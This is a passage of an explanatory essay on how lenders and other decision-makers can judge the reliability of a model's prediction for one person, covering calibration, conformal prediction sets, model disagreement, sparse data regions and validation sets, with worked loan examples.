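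Data can still show that a set of estimates is wrong, and Roth and colleagues' Reconcile procedure relies on this. Suppose an expert trains an alternative to the bank's model and runs both on 10,000 past borrowers who were in neither model's training data.

1. The expert finds the people about whom the models differ by more than 0.10, and separates those whom the rival rates higher from those whom the bank's model rates higher. Suppose the rival rates 400 of them higher, at 0.62 on average, compared with 0.48 from the bank's model.
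2. The expert checks how many of the 400 repaid. The true rate cannot match both averages, so at least one model must be wrong about the group. If 236 repaid, which is 59%, the bank's average is 11 percentage points too low.
3. The bank adds 0.11 to its estimate for everyone in the group. If the self-employed applicant belongs to it, her estimate rises from 0.47 to 0.58, and she gets the loan.
4. The expert compares the models again and repeats the steps until they differ about very few people.

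The process must end because every correction lowers the model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero. If the group makes up a share $\mu$ of the population and the correction is $\Delta$, the error falls by exactly $\mu\Delta^2$. In this example, that is $0.04 \times 0.11^2$, or about 0.0005. Two parties who accept the same data therefore cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of people, unless one of them refuses to correct a model that the data have shown to be wrong.

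This weakens the complaint that a bank has no way to choose between equally accurate models, since the bank could use their disagreement to improve them. But the procedure guarantees only that the models agree. They can agree about the self-employed applicant and both be wrong, and the correction of 0.11, which was right on average for the 400 people, may be wrong for her.

To guarantee with 95% confidence that the models differ by more than 0.10 for at most 20% of people, the theorem by Roth and colleagues requires over 25 million fresh cases. They describe the amount of data required as remarkably small because it does not grow with the complexity of the models, but it is still large for most lenders. The 25 million figure is a worst case, and ordinary models would probably need far fewer cases. Even so, a bank with a few thousand records cannot rely on the guarantee.

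They also consider Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom two models still disagree after the procedure. They can say nothing about his true probability. They argue that because few people are in his position, the decision-maker can send his case to a panel of experts or give him the benefit of the doubt.

Roth and colleagues propose attaching a set of fresh cases to a model so that outsiders can challenge it repeatedly. Anybody can name a group for which the model's average estimate seems wrong, and the software corrects the model if the group's share of the data, multiplied by the size of the error, is large enough. For the 400 borrowers, the product is $0.04 \times 0.11 = 0.0044$. For 17 people in 10,000, it could never exceed 0.0017, even if the model gave each a repayment probability of 0 and all 17 repaid. The method therefore suits a consumer group better than an applicant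 who complains that the bank has seen hardly anyone like her.

### Why a calibrated model can misjudge someone

A bank may answer that its scores are reliable because its model is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match what happens. Of all the people to whom it gives a score of 0.47, 47% repay:

$$\Pr\big(y = 1 \mid \hat{p}(x) = v\big) = v \quad \text{for every score } v.$$

A calibrated score matches the average outcome of the people who receive it, but it can be wrong for each of them. Suppose 100 loan applicants score 0.47. Half are salaried and would repay 64% of the time, while the other half are self-employed and would repay 30% of the time. The average is 47%, so the score is calibrated, but it is too low for the salaried applicants and too high for the self-employed ones. If the bank's rule is to approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, relying on this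 score would make it reject 50 salaried applicants who meet that threshold.

A model that ignores the features and gives everyone the overall repayment rate is also calibrated, but it would have a worse Brier score than a model that uses informative features. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimates and the outcomes (1 for repaying, 0 for defaulting), so lower is better. In this example, a model that gives all 100 people 0.47 has an expected Brier score of 0.249, while one that gives 0.64 to the salaried and 0.30 to the self-employed has an expected score of 0.220.

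Multicalibration is a stricter test, which requires the estimates to match the outcomes within each of many groups. It would expose the mistake about salaried applicants if they were one of those groups. However, Roth and colleagues note that two multicalibrated models can still disagree about many individuals. The tolerance also has to be wider for smaller groups, because the data measure their averages less precisely. If one group is a hundredth the size of another, the error that can go undetected in the smaller group is about ten times as large.

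The self-employed applicant should therefore ask how well the model is calibrated for recently self-employed people. There may be data on only 17 such people, 8 of whom repaid, which is consistent with a score of either 0.30 or 0.65.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a way to report uncertainty as a set of possible outcomes, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, use a version for yes-or-no outcomes called split conformal prediction. For a lender, it works as follows:

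1. Train a model on some of the past loans, and keep $n$ others for calibration.
2. For each calibration loan, find the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and subtract it from 1. The result, the nonconformity score, is high when the model rated the actual outcome unlikely.
3. Choose the acceptable share of misses, $\alpha$. Sort the nonconformity scores from low to high and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
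4. For a new applicant, compute the nonconformity score that each possible outcome would have. Put every outcome with a score of $q$ or less into her prediction set.

Suppose a bank uses nine calibration loans and accepts 20% misses.

| Estimated chance of repaying | Outcome | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Repaid | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | Repaid | 0.10 |
| 0.88 | Repaid | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | Defaulted | 0.20 |
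| 0.75 | Repaid | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | Repaid | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | Defaulted | 0.35 |
| 0.42 | Repaid | 0.58 |
| 0.81 | Defaulted | 0.81 |

The position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so $q$ is 0.58. For the self-employed applicant, the nonconformity score is 0.53 for repaying and 0.47 for defaulting. Both are below 0.58, so her set contains both outcomes. An applicant with an estimate of 0.85 gets a set that contains only repayment.

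The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If a new applicant comes from the same population as the nine borrowers, her nonconformity score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case her set contains the true outcome. The argument holds for any model, but a poor model will produce more sets that contain both outcomes.

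A set with both outcomes is a sensible reason to send a case to a reviewer. But the warehouse worker and the self-employed applicant get the same set, because this method uses only the estimate of 0.47 and not the number of records it is based on. The set shows that the bank cannot tell whether either applicant will repay, but not whether more data would help.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) argues that a noisy yes-or-no outcome is the wrong thing to predict, and that an interval for its probability would be more useful. The paper then proves a lower limit on the width of any such interval that must be valid without assumptions about the data. As the rain example shows, if every applicant's features are unique, the data cannot rule out that each person's true probability is 0 or 1, so a valid interval usually has to extend to 0 or 1. The much narrower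 interval from 0.26 to 0.69 avoids this only because it describes the average of a group.

### Coverage on average and coverage for one person

The 80% guarantee is an average over all applicants, so it may not hold for a particular group of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges can be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall, as long as they are right for everyone else.

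With $C(X)$ for the prediction set of a person with features $X$, and $Y$ for that person's outcome, the guarantee on average (marginal coverage) is

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

whereas a patient would want the guarantee to hold for people with exactly their features (conditional coverage):

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

Barber and colleagues credit earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman with proving that, without assumptions about the population, no useful method can guarantee how often its predictions will be right for people with exactly the same features. When features such as income can take any value, a method with this guarantee for every possible population would have to give intervals of infinite average length for almost everybody. The data probably include nobody with exactly a given person's features, so they can't rule out that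 such people behave differently from their nearest neighbours. For a loan, the equivalent of an infinite interval is a set that contains both outcomes.

Barber and colleagues then ask whether a method can give a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. An easy but wasteful way is to make the intervals wide enough to miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every miss falls within the same 10% of patients, the miss rate in that group is 5%. Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better, so a doctor who wanted to guarantee 95% coverage for all such groups would have to give intervals about as wide as those for 99.5% coverage overall.

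These results apply to guarantees that hold for every possible population. A bank that assumes similar people repay at similar rates can get closer to conditional coverage as its data grow. A bank can also guarantee coverage within a limited number of predefined groups by calibrating separately for each. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that many recent methods are designed to provide something between average coverage and coverage for each individual.

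Separate calibration also requires enough data from each group. At 90% coverage, every borrower in a group with eight or fewer calibration loans gets a set with both outcomes, because the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list. With 17 loans, $q$ is the highest nonconformity score, so one badly wrong prediction among them could give nearly everyone in the group a set with both outcomes, which would accurately reflect how little the bank knows about them.

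### Uneven coverage in German unemployment data

Broden and colleagues measured how far average coverage can mislead. They used German administrative records to predict whether a newly unemployed person would stay out of work for more than a year, a prediction employment agencies use to decide how much support to offer. They trained models on up to 25,000 cases from before 2015, calibrated them on 86,692 cases from 2015 and tested them on 89,710 from 2016. They varied the training data, features and model type to produce 900 versions, all with a target of 90% coverage.

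The average prediction set contained between 1.11 and 1.33 outcomes, depending on the version. Since each set held either one outcome or two, between 11% and 33% of people had sets that included both. When the possible outcomes were low, medium and high risk, the average set contained between 1.90 and 2.27 of the three.

Coverage in the yes-or-no task looked fine overall but varied between groups.

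| Group | Median coverage across the 900 versions |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.17% |
| Women | 91.00% |
| Non-Germans | 91.14% |
| Non-German men | 92.7% |
| Non-German women | 88.60% |

An auditor who checked sex and nationality separately would have found nothing wrong. The combined figure for non-Germans obscures the difference between a miss rate of about 7% for the men and 11% for the women. Median coverage for non-German women was only 1.4 percentage points below the target, but their coverage varied widely between versions and was considerably lower than the median in some.

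The versions that gave the most definite answers tended to be worse for non-German women. Compared with a simple statistical model, random forests and boosted trees gave smaller sets on average but lowered coverage for these women by about 2 percentage points. Sending people with two possible outcomes to a caseworker would not catch such mistakes, because the set contains only one outcome, which is wrong. Leaving all non-Germans out of the training data changed coverage for non-German women by only about 0.1 percentage points, so adding more of them might not have solved the problem.

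The study covers only one country and one task. Labour markets also change between years, which weakens the assumption that calibration and test cases come from the same population. The study still gives a person in a small group good reason to ask for coverage within that group. Broden and colleagues recommend prioritising equal coverage where the system decides most cases alone. They recommend sets of similar size across groups where people review many cases, since earlier research suggests that reviewers may hold a larger set against the person.

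### The right to be an exception

If nobody can guarantee a prediction for one person, a decision-maker may need a different kind of justification for relying on it. Cen and Raghavan argue that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. They say a decision-maker should not presume that an accurate model suits a particular person, and should use it to inflict harm only after taking due care to rule out that the person is an exception. The care required depends on how serious the harm is.

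They assess this by three factors:

- **Individualisation** is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account, and whether the training data contain enough that applies to such a person.
- **Uncertainty** includes both the epistemic and the aleatoric kind. More information about a person can reduce only the epistemic kind.
- **Harm** sets the standard for the other two. The more a decision could hurt someone, the more individualised and certain the prediction has to be.

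To illustrate the role of harm, Cen and Raghavan describe a rule that decides at birth whether to confine someone for life as a future murderer. The rule could use everything known about the newborn and still be indefensible, because so much that matters has not happened yet. Using a model to predict a student's college results also means holding the student responsible for how earlier students performed, although the student is free to do better.

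A decision-maker can violate this right without making an error. For example, flipping a coin is an unacceptable way for a court to choose sentences, even for the defendants who happen to get the sentence they deserve. A careful decision can also turn out to be wrong without violating anyone's right. Under this standard, people who cannot prove that a prediction was wrong, such as refused borrowers or defendants jailed before trial, can still ask whether the decision-maker had enough evidence to rely on it.

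Cen and Raghavan describe a way to challenge a decision that is modelled on American employment discrimination cases. The person first shows that the decision-maker did not properly consider harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person can defeat this defence by proposing an alternative procedure that avoids both problems.

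The self-employed applicant can argue that the bank treated 17 records as if they were 4,000. The warehouse worker can point only to aleatoric uncertainty, so his complaint is about the bank's threshold. Cen and Raghavan do not separate the two cases this sharply, because they count both kinds of uncertainty against the decision-maker.

### Is the best estimate enough?

A bank that wants to minimise its expected costs has a strong reply to the self-employed applicant. Let $c_B$ be the cost of a bad loan and $c_G$ the cost of turning away a good borrower. On average, approving her costs $c_B(1-\bar{p})$ and refusing her costs $c_G\,\bar{p}$, so the bank should refuse whenever

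$$\bar{p} < \frac{c_B}{c_B + c_G}.$$

This rule depends only on the average, $\bar{p}$. The spread around it cancels out, because the true rate is as likely to be better than 0.47 as worse. The bank loses the same amount on average by approving, whether the estimate rests on 17 records or 4,000. Cen and Raghavan do not address this objection, which is correct if the bank must decide immediately with the information it has.

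The bank can usually investigate before deciding, however. Suppose each kind of mistake costs it £1,000. If it knew the true repayment rate of people like the self-employed applicant, it would approve her if the rate was above 0.50 and refuse her otherwise. Given the spread in her case, knowing the rate would save the bank about £70 on average, so a check that came close to revealing it would be worth paying for if it cost less than that. For the warehouse worker, the saving would be a fraction of a penny, because knowing the rate would almost never change the decision. An expected-cost calculation that includes the option to investigate therefore treats the two applicants differently.

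New facts about a particular person can be worth more than better knowledge of the group. In the contracts example, asking applicants about their contracts prevented 20 mistakes in every 100 applications, which saved £200 per applicant at the same prices. The same could be true for the warehouse worker, so the bank's 4,000 records don't justify ignoring evidence that none of them contain.

The formula also includes only the bank's costs. If a wrongful refusal harms the applicant as much as the bank, including both harms doubles the weight of that mistake and lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.33. Both applicants should then get their loans. This is a good argument for a lower threshold when refusals do serious damage, but a lower threshold by itself gives no special protection to the person with 17 records. Defaulting can also hurt the borrower, and including that harm would raise the threshold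 again.

Epistemic uncertainty matters when the same mistake affects many people. If the true repayment rate for people like the self-employed applicant is 0.60, the bank is wrong to refuse each of them, and it will keep doing so because it never collects the records that would correct its estimate. The bank also turns away many good borrowers from the warehouse worker's group, but its estimate of that group's repayment rate is right. Cen and Raghavan stress that automated rules repeat their mistakes on a scale that individual human judgements do not. An expected-cost calculation for one application leaves out this repetition and what the bank would learn from lending to a few more people like the self-employed applicant.

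A duty of care concerns how someone reaches a decision, so good average results do not satisfy it. A doctor who operates without ordering a cheap and informative test is careless even if operating was the best choice on the available evidence. The same reasoning supports a duty on the bank to ask the self-employed applicant for recent invoices and contracts before refusing her, since it knows its estimate is weak. This reasoning does not support a duty to lend to her, because those documents may confirm the refusal.

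The extent of that duty depends on what a review costs and how much harm a refusal does. Cen and Raghavan leave measuring that harm to other work. If a review costs £20, the bank should carry one out in its own interest. If it costs £500, it would cost more than the bank expects to save, and she would have to show that a wrongful refusal would harm her seriously enough to justify the difference.

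## People who resemble few cases in the data

The bank's estimate for the self-employed applicant rests on 17 earlier borrowers, and some applicants have nobody like them in the records. A sparse region is a combination of characteristics for which the data contain few or no similar cases. A model still produces a score for applicants in a sparse region, and it looks the same as any other score. That score can depend more on the type of model than on any past borrower.

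### Where the records stop

Suppose a second bank has always required borrowers to have at least two years in the same work and now drops the rule. Its records contain nobody with less than two years. Of the borrowers with exactly two years, 52% repaid, and the repayment rate rises by 4 percentage points with each further year. A man who has spent six months in his current work applies. Three common types of model treat him in different ways.

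| Type of model | What it does | Estimate | Decision at a threshold of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Extends its line 18 months past the last borrower | 0.46 | Refusal |
| Decision tree | Repeats the average of its nearest leaf (final group), borrowers with two to three years | 0.54 | Approval |
| Nearest-neighbour rule | Averages the ten closest borrowers, who all have two years | 0.52 | Approval |

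All three can fit the bank's records about equally well, so the bank can't tell from them which is right about him. The true rate might be 0.30 if most new ventures fail early, or 0.65 if people seldom leave a job without savings.

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes a tree's extrapolation as flat and a linear model's as overly confident. In simulations in *Progression* (2024), a random forest did worst of four methods whenever the test cases went well beyond the training data. Linear extrapolation also had limits when the true relationship was curved.

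Neural networks can become more confident in their predictions as cases get further from the training data. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, trained three network designs on an invented problem with two features. In two of them, confidence rose with distance. In the third, a transformer, it rose in some directions and fell in others.

A bank can have good reasons to trust a model's predictions for applicants who resemble few cases in its data, such as other lenders' experience with new businesses. Those reasons then justify the decision, rather than the model's accuracy on established workers, and the bank should be able to produce them.

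### How quickly similar people run out

Suppose a bank has 10,000 past borrowers and sorts each feature into five equally common bands. If the features are unrelated, 2,000 borrowers share an applicant's income band. Of these, 400 also share the applicant's age band, and 80 of those share the same band for existing debts. Matching on time in current work leaves 16, and matching on loan size leaves about 3. With a sixth feature, applicants have fewer than one match on average.

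The German Credit data has 20 features but only 1,000 loans. Even if each feature had only two possible values, there would be more than a million combinations. Features in real data are also related, which gives typical applicants more matches and unusual applicants fewer. Older people tend to have been in their jobs longer, so a 50-year-old with 20 years in the same job has many matches, while a 50-year-old who started last spring has few.

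A model doesn't need exact matches if it can learn the effect of each feature separately. For example, it can learn the effects of income and time in current work from everybody in the data, then add them. This fails when the effect of one feature depends on another. A short time in current work may be a bad sign for an employee who keeps losing jobs but harmless for a consultant with a long contract, and a model can't learn the difference if the bank's data includes hardly any such consultants.

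### Rare people, changed populations and missing facts

Cen and Raghavan argue that a data-driven rule can misjudge people for several reasons, not only, as is commonly thought, because its training data represents them poorly. Each reason calls for a different remedy. If poor representation were the only reason, a decision-maker could predict fairly easily whom the rule would misjudge.

A dataset may include only one patient with a particular medical condition. Training for good average performance puts little weight on a model's errors for that patient. More records of similar patients would help.

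A population can also change. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a model trained on criminal cases in the United States and used in the United Kingdom. Adding more American records would not make the model suitable there. A bank that expands abroad, or lends through a recession for the first time, has the same problem if it relies on data from its old loans.

The model may also lack a relevant fact. A computer science department that selects graduate students by degree subject and grades may reject people who studied something else but have useful work experience. Even if it has records of many applicants with the same subjects and grades, the department also needs to collect data on work experience. Finally, a model may be too simple for the pattern, as when a developer fits a straight line to a curve, in which case the developer needs a more flexible model.

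The self-employed applicant may have more than one of these problems. The 17 similar borrowers in the data are too few, they may have borrowed before her clients began hiring online, and none of their files would show a two-year contract. Counting similar records reliably detects only the first problem.

### Measuring how isolated someone is

Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, propose two warnings that depend on the data and not on the model. For a loan applicant, the calculation runs as follows:

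1. Scale every feature from 0 to 1 and find the $k$ past borrowers closest to the applicant. The usual setting is $k = 10$. Record the distance to the tenth, $\rho$, which is large if she is isolated.
2. Compute the same distance, $\rho_j$, for each of the $n$ past borrowers, and find the share whose distance is no larger than hers:

$$r = \frac{|\{j : \rho_j \leq \rho\}|}{n}.$$

3. Estimate what share of the records are outliers. If the answer is 10%, set $\mu = 0.90$, and set $\sigma = 0.10$ to allow for error in that estimate. With $\Phi$ for the area under a standard bell curve up to a given point, the probability that she lies outside the data is

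$$P_o = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

4. Find the share $p$ of her ten neighbours who repaid. The uncertainty of the region is the entropy of their outcomes, which is 0 if all ten had the same outcome and 1 if they split evenly:

$$P_u = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

5. Combine the two. The strong warning requires both problems, and the weak warning requires at least one:

$$\text{strong} = P_o P_u, \qquad \text{weak} = P_o + P_u - P_o P_u.$$

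Suppose the self-employed applicant is at least as isolated as 96% of past borrowers, and four of her ten neighbours repaid. Then $P_o = \Phi(0.6) = 0.73$ and $P_u = 0.97$. The table compares her with the warehouse worker, who has the same score but resembles thousands of past borrowers, and with a translator whose ten distant neighbours all defaulted.

| Applicant | $r$ | Neighbours who repaid | $P_o$ | $P_u$ | Strong warning | Weak warning |
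|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed applicant | 0.96 | 4 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Warehouse worker | 0.40 | 5 of 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Translator | 0.99 | 0 of 10 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

Unlike the weak warning, the strong warning distinguishes between the two applicants who score 0.47. But it misses the translator, whose neighbours agree with one another and may have little in common with her. Shahbazi and Asudeh illustrate this danger with a classifier that is over 90% accurate but misjudges an isolated case. The case's nearest neighbours all have the same label, and its true label is the other one. Someone who argues that she falls in a sparse region should therefore ask for $P_o$ by itself.

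Neither $P_o$ nor $P_u$ is the probability of a wrong decision. With these settings, $P_o$ cannot exceed 0.84, because $r$ cannot exceed 1. A person slightly more isolated than every past borrower gets the same value as someone a hundred times further away. The formulas also treat isolation and uncertainty as independent, although both are calculated from the same ten neighbours.

In lending, entropy can be high even when most of a person's neighbours repaid. If nine of ten did, $P_u$ is 0.47. Shahbazi and Asudeh tested their warnings on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, of whom 22% defaulted. A customer whose neighbours defaulted at that rate would have a $P_u$ of 0.76, and the weak warning would be at least as high. Their published algorithm reduces this problem by ranking each person's entropy against everyone else's, as it does with distance.

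In the Taiwanese data, models were repeatedly trained on 5,000 customers and tested on 10,000 others. Errors became more common as either warning rose. The same pattern appeared in invented data and in records of incomes, house prices, text and images, with several types of model. However, the experiments compared errors with the combined warnings, not with isolation alone. Any model will make more errors where similar people have different outcomes, so part of the pattern was bound to appear. The results support using the warnings to select cases for review, but they don't show how much isolation adds to the risk of error.

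### Can software recognise unfamiliar people?

Researchers usually score a detector of unfamiliar cases by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar case as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested methods for detecting unfamiliar patients on two collections of intensive care records. Several methods scored above 95 when the familiar and unfamiliar patients came from different collections. When the researchers instead split each collection by age, treating only patients over 70 as familiar, the best score was about 52 in one collection and 57 in the other. When they split patients by ethnicity, the best score was 61. The low scores may partly be because younger and older patients can have similar measurements. To rule that out, the researchers multiplied a single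 measurement by ten, and the best detectors still scored only 78 to 84.

The detector can therefore fail to flag an applicant from a group that is entirely missing from the data. This happens when her features look ordinary, even if they mean something different for people like her.

The opposite mistake is also common. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested 17 detectors on 14 tables of data in which every test case came from a new person, place or period. The detectors had to flag cases from categories missing from the reference data without flagging new members of known categories. Distance to the nearest neighbours scored 74 on average, while the model's confidence scored 57 and fell as low as 13 on one table. The researchers' method, which combines distances with confidence, scored 82.

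Even that method wrongly flagged half the familiar cases when it was sensitive enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A bank using a detector with similar accuracy would send half its ordinary applicants to a reviewer. The comparison is loose because the method looks for unknown categories, while a bank knows that every loan ends in repayment or default and is looking for unusual people.

Wu and colleagues also found that ordinary tests overstate how well detectors perform. If a developer splits records at random, the same customer can appear in both the reference data and the test, so familiar cases look more familiar than they will in use. For one detector, this raised the average score from 74 to 86. To correct this, they leave whole groups out of the reference data and measure how unusual those people look compared with the rest. A bank could leave out one branch or one month of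 applications to learn how unfamiliar an ordinary newcomer looks.

The usual statements of uncertainty can be badly unreliable for cases far from the data, which makes a warning especially important there. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways to attach a 95% interval to a numerical prediction. On ordinary test cases, intervals from the conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time. Under new conditions, such as concrete older than any in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Intervals from tree-based methods stopped widening beyond the training range.

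The twelfth method, which could decline to answer, did so for 85% of these cases. For the few concrete samples where it did answer, its intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. Improvements on the original validation data also barely predicted which settings would work in the new conditions. These tests used engineering problems, but they give an applicant who resembles few others in the data good reason to doubt that a bank's overall validation result applies to her.

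### When equally good models agree by default

The man with six months in his current work shows that models can agree with each other and still be wrong. If the second bank retrains its decision tree 100 times on resampled records, every version will give him the average of its nearest leaf, about 0.54, and approve him. If the bank has plenty of records and retrains the linear model instead, nearly every version will extend almost the same line to about 0.46 and refuse him. His conflict ratio is close to 0 in both cases, but the two sets of models give opposite answers, so nearly all the models in one set must be wrong.

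The theorem by Freiesleben and colleagues that links disagreement between models to error doesn't help a person who resembles few cases in the data if all the models agree about him. The theorem sets a minimum for the chance of error, and that minimum is zero when the models agree, so the true chance could be anything from 0 to 1. All the models in their definition come from one selection process and one dataset, so they share any assumptions built into that process about people unlike those in the data.

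Comparing models with one another also does not compare a new case with the training cases, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out. Agreement is even weaker evidence that a case is familiar when the models are trees. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) compared sets of neural networks with sets of boosted trees. Epistemic uncertainty was clearly the best signal of unfamiliar cases for the networks on every dataset, but not always for the trees, probably because trees do not extend their patterns into new regions and can make confident predictions there. Making the models larger can also hide disagreement. In an experiment in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), random forests differed less from one another as the number of trees in each rose from 1 to 64, particularly in the gaps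 between training cases.

*A 6 or a 9?* (2025) views agreement between models more favourably, as a sign that a case resembles the training data. In its tests on hospital data, accuracy was close to 100% when the models agreed and close to chance when they split evenly. This is good evidence that agreement usually goes with accuracy, but weaker evidence about isolated people, because a test set may contain too few of them to affect the average.

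When a person resembles few cases in the data, agreement between models proves little, though disagreement is informative. A bank that wants to rely on agreement should include different types of model and report how isolated the person is in the data.

### A reason why the pattern does not fit

Huang and Grote treat "failure to generalize" as a separate ground for contesting a decision. They assume that the developer has tested the model properly and that it is accurate overall. The person affected argues only that a pattern which holds for most people does not hold for him.

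To make that argument, Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, must know that the model would not have predicted chronic fatigue if he ate meat, which he can learn from a counterfactual explanation. He must also know how diet, iron and his condition are connected. Huang and Grote admit that this is a lot to expect. Finding the right explanation means knowing where the model is weak, and a developer who knew that would have tried to fix it. Huang and Grote suggest relying on case workers who know the subject and remember earlier challenges.

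The vegan patient's argument does not depend on sparse data, since the hospital may have thousands of vegan patients much like him on the recorded features. If thalassemia is not one of those features, a distance measure would not flag him. The self-employed applicant can show that few cases in the data resemble hers, but so far she has no reason to think that the bank's pattern misrepresents her.

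When an applicant resembles few past borrowers, the bank has little evidence for its estimate, but the estimate could be either too high or too low. That can be enough to justify a review of the decision, but not a reversal. To strengthen her challenge, she could ask what kind of people the 17 borrowers were. If most were seasonal traders and she is an accountant with monthly fees, she can explain why their record is a poor guide to hers.

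Even a good explanation may remove the basis for a prediction without supporting the opposite prediction. Thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness. Yaojun has shown that the basis for the model's prediction does not apply to him, but he could still be at high risk for another reason. Likewise, if the 17 traders are irrelevant, the bank has no good estimate for the accountant, and she still has to show that she is likely to repay.

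### Who counts as similar?

A bank can object that nobody is isolated in an absolute sense, because similarity depends on the distance measure. Huang and Grote call the idea of a sensible similarity measure contentious, and simple arithmetic supports their view.

Suppose incomes in a bank's records run from £10,000 to £100,000 and ages from 18 to 78. If the bank scales both to run from 0 to 1, an income gap of £20,000 counts as 0.22 and an age gap of six years as 0.10. Adding one customer who earns £1 million changes how similar the other customers appear to each other. The same income gap now counts as 0.02, so a borrower who differs only by £20,000 in income becomes a closer match than one who differs only by six years in age.

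Categories cause a similar problem. Shahbazi and Asudeh follow the standard practice of giving each category its own column of zeros and ones. Changing "employed" to "self-employed" then alters two columns, so two people who differ only in this respect are 1.41 apart, which is more than the distance between the lowest and highest incomes in the data. A self-employed person may look isolated largely because of this coding.

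Shahbazi and Asudeh tried six distance measures and found broadly consistent results. But two of the six, "cityblock" and "Manhattan", are names for the same measure, and the test used invented data with only two features. The test doesn't show which features should count, or how much, when there are twenty.

A better measure of distance gives more weight to features that help predict the outcome. Wu and colleagues included one in their detector, and the detector's average score fell by 2.4 points when they removed it. But such a measure ignores differences in features that have not mattered before, and those differences may be what make a new person different.

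The bank should also choose its distance measures before anyone complains, so that neither side can pick one that suits its argument. If she has few close matches in the data by every reasonable measure, the objection is much weaker.

### Is everyone an exception?

Almost everybody is unusual in some respect. If a bank uses 20 unrelated features and counts the rarest 5% of values on each as unusual, 64% of applicants will have at least one unusual value. A right to a review for anyone with an unusual value would therefore cover most applicants.

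Ranking people by isolation, as Shahbazi and Asudeh do, avoids this. Only a tenth of past borrowers can be in the most isolated tenth, even if every borrower is unusual in some detail. A single rare value also matters little if the person closely resembles many others in everything else.

But a rank only shows how isolated a borrower is compared with other borrowers. In a small dataset with many features, a typical borrower may have no close neighbours and still rank as well represented. In a huge dataset, some people in the most isolated tenth may have hundreds of close matches. The self-employed applicant has 17 similar records, and her estimate would be just as uncertain if everyone else's were more uncertain. The bank should therefore disclose the number of similar borrowers as well as the rank.

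## What a validation set must represent

If the bank discloses that it has records of 17 similar borrowers, the self-employed applicant knows how little evidence it has, but she needs results from a validation set to learn how often its model is wrong about such people. The bank will probably answer her complaint with an overall figure, such as 95% accuracy on 1,000 past loans. Whether that figure applies to her depends on who the borrowers were, when and where they borrowed, and what the bank recorded as a success.

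### The people, the place and the period

A validation set should contain the kinds of people the system now judges, in roughly the same proportions. Suppose a bank's model is right about 96% of employees and 80% of self-employed people. If 5% of the validation cases are self-employed, its measured accuracy is 95%. The bank then launches an app, and 40% of the new applicants are self-employed. Accuracy for these applicants is about 90%, although the model has not changed.

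A validation set with the correct proportions can still work against the self-employed applicant. If people like her make up 2% of applicants, a proportional set of 1,000 cases includes about 20, which is too few to measure anything precisely. The bank would do better to include several hundred and give each one less weight when it calculates the overall figure.

Conditions also change over time. Huang and Grote note that models that do very well in training can fail in use for this reason. A developer can detect this problem by testing on a later year, as Broden and colleagues did, but not by drawing validation cases at random from the same years as the training data.

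Even the most recent validation cases are old, because outcomes take time to observe. A bank that follows each loan for a year before recording the outcome can only test its model on people who borrowed at least a year ago. The applicant can ask for the error rate in each quarter. If it has been rising, the average over the whole period probably understates how often the model is wrong now.

A feature's meaning can change too. The formula for the SCHUFA score changed in March 2026. If a German bank uses the score in its own model and last validated that model on loans from before the change, it tested the model on the old score, which it no longer receives. To validate the model on the new score, the bank would have to obtain new scores for the old borrowers or wait for the outcomes of new loans.

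### Outcomes that measure what the decision is about

Developers often cannot observe what they want to predict, so they predict a stand-in. One of Huang and Grote's examples is a medical system that predicted health costs when the aim was to identify health needs. A very ill patient who has trouble getting treatment can have low costs, and a model trained on costs will rate this patient as healthy. If the validation set also records costs, the prediction will count as correct, and adding more of the same data would not expose the mistake.

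Lenders face a milder version of this problem. Suppose a bank counts every loan that becomes 90 days overdue as bad. Of 100 loans to self-employed people, 20 become that overdue, but 12 of those borrowers repay in full after their own clients pay them. The bank records an 80% repayment rate, although 92% repaid. If a model would have refused those 12 people, the validation report counts the refusals as correct even though all 12 repaid.

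An applicant who learns what happened after day 90 can therefore challenge the bank's evidence about everyone in her position. The bank may reply that late payment is expensive, so it wants to avoid late payers as well as defaulters. If that really is its policy, the 90-day measure is the right one, and she is objecting to the policy.

### Refused applicants have no repayment record

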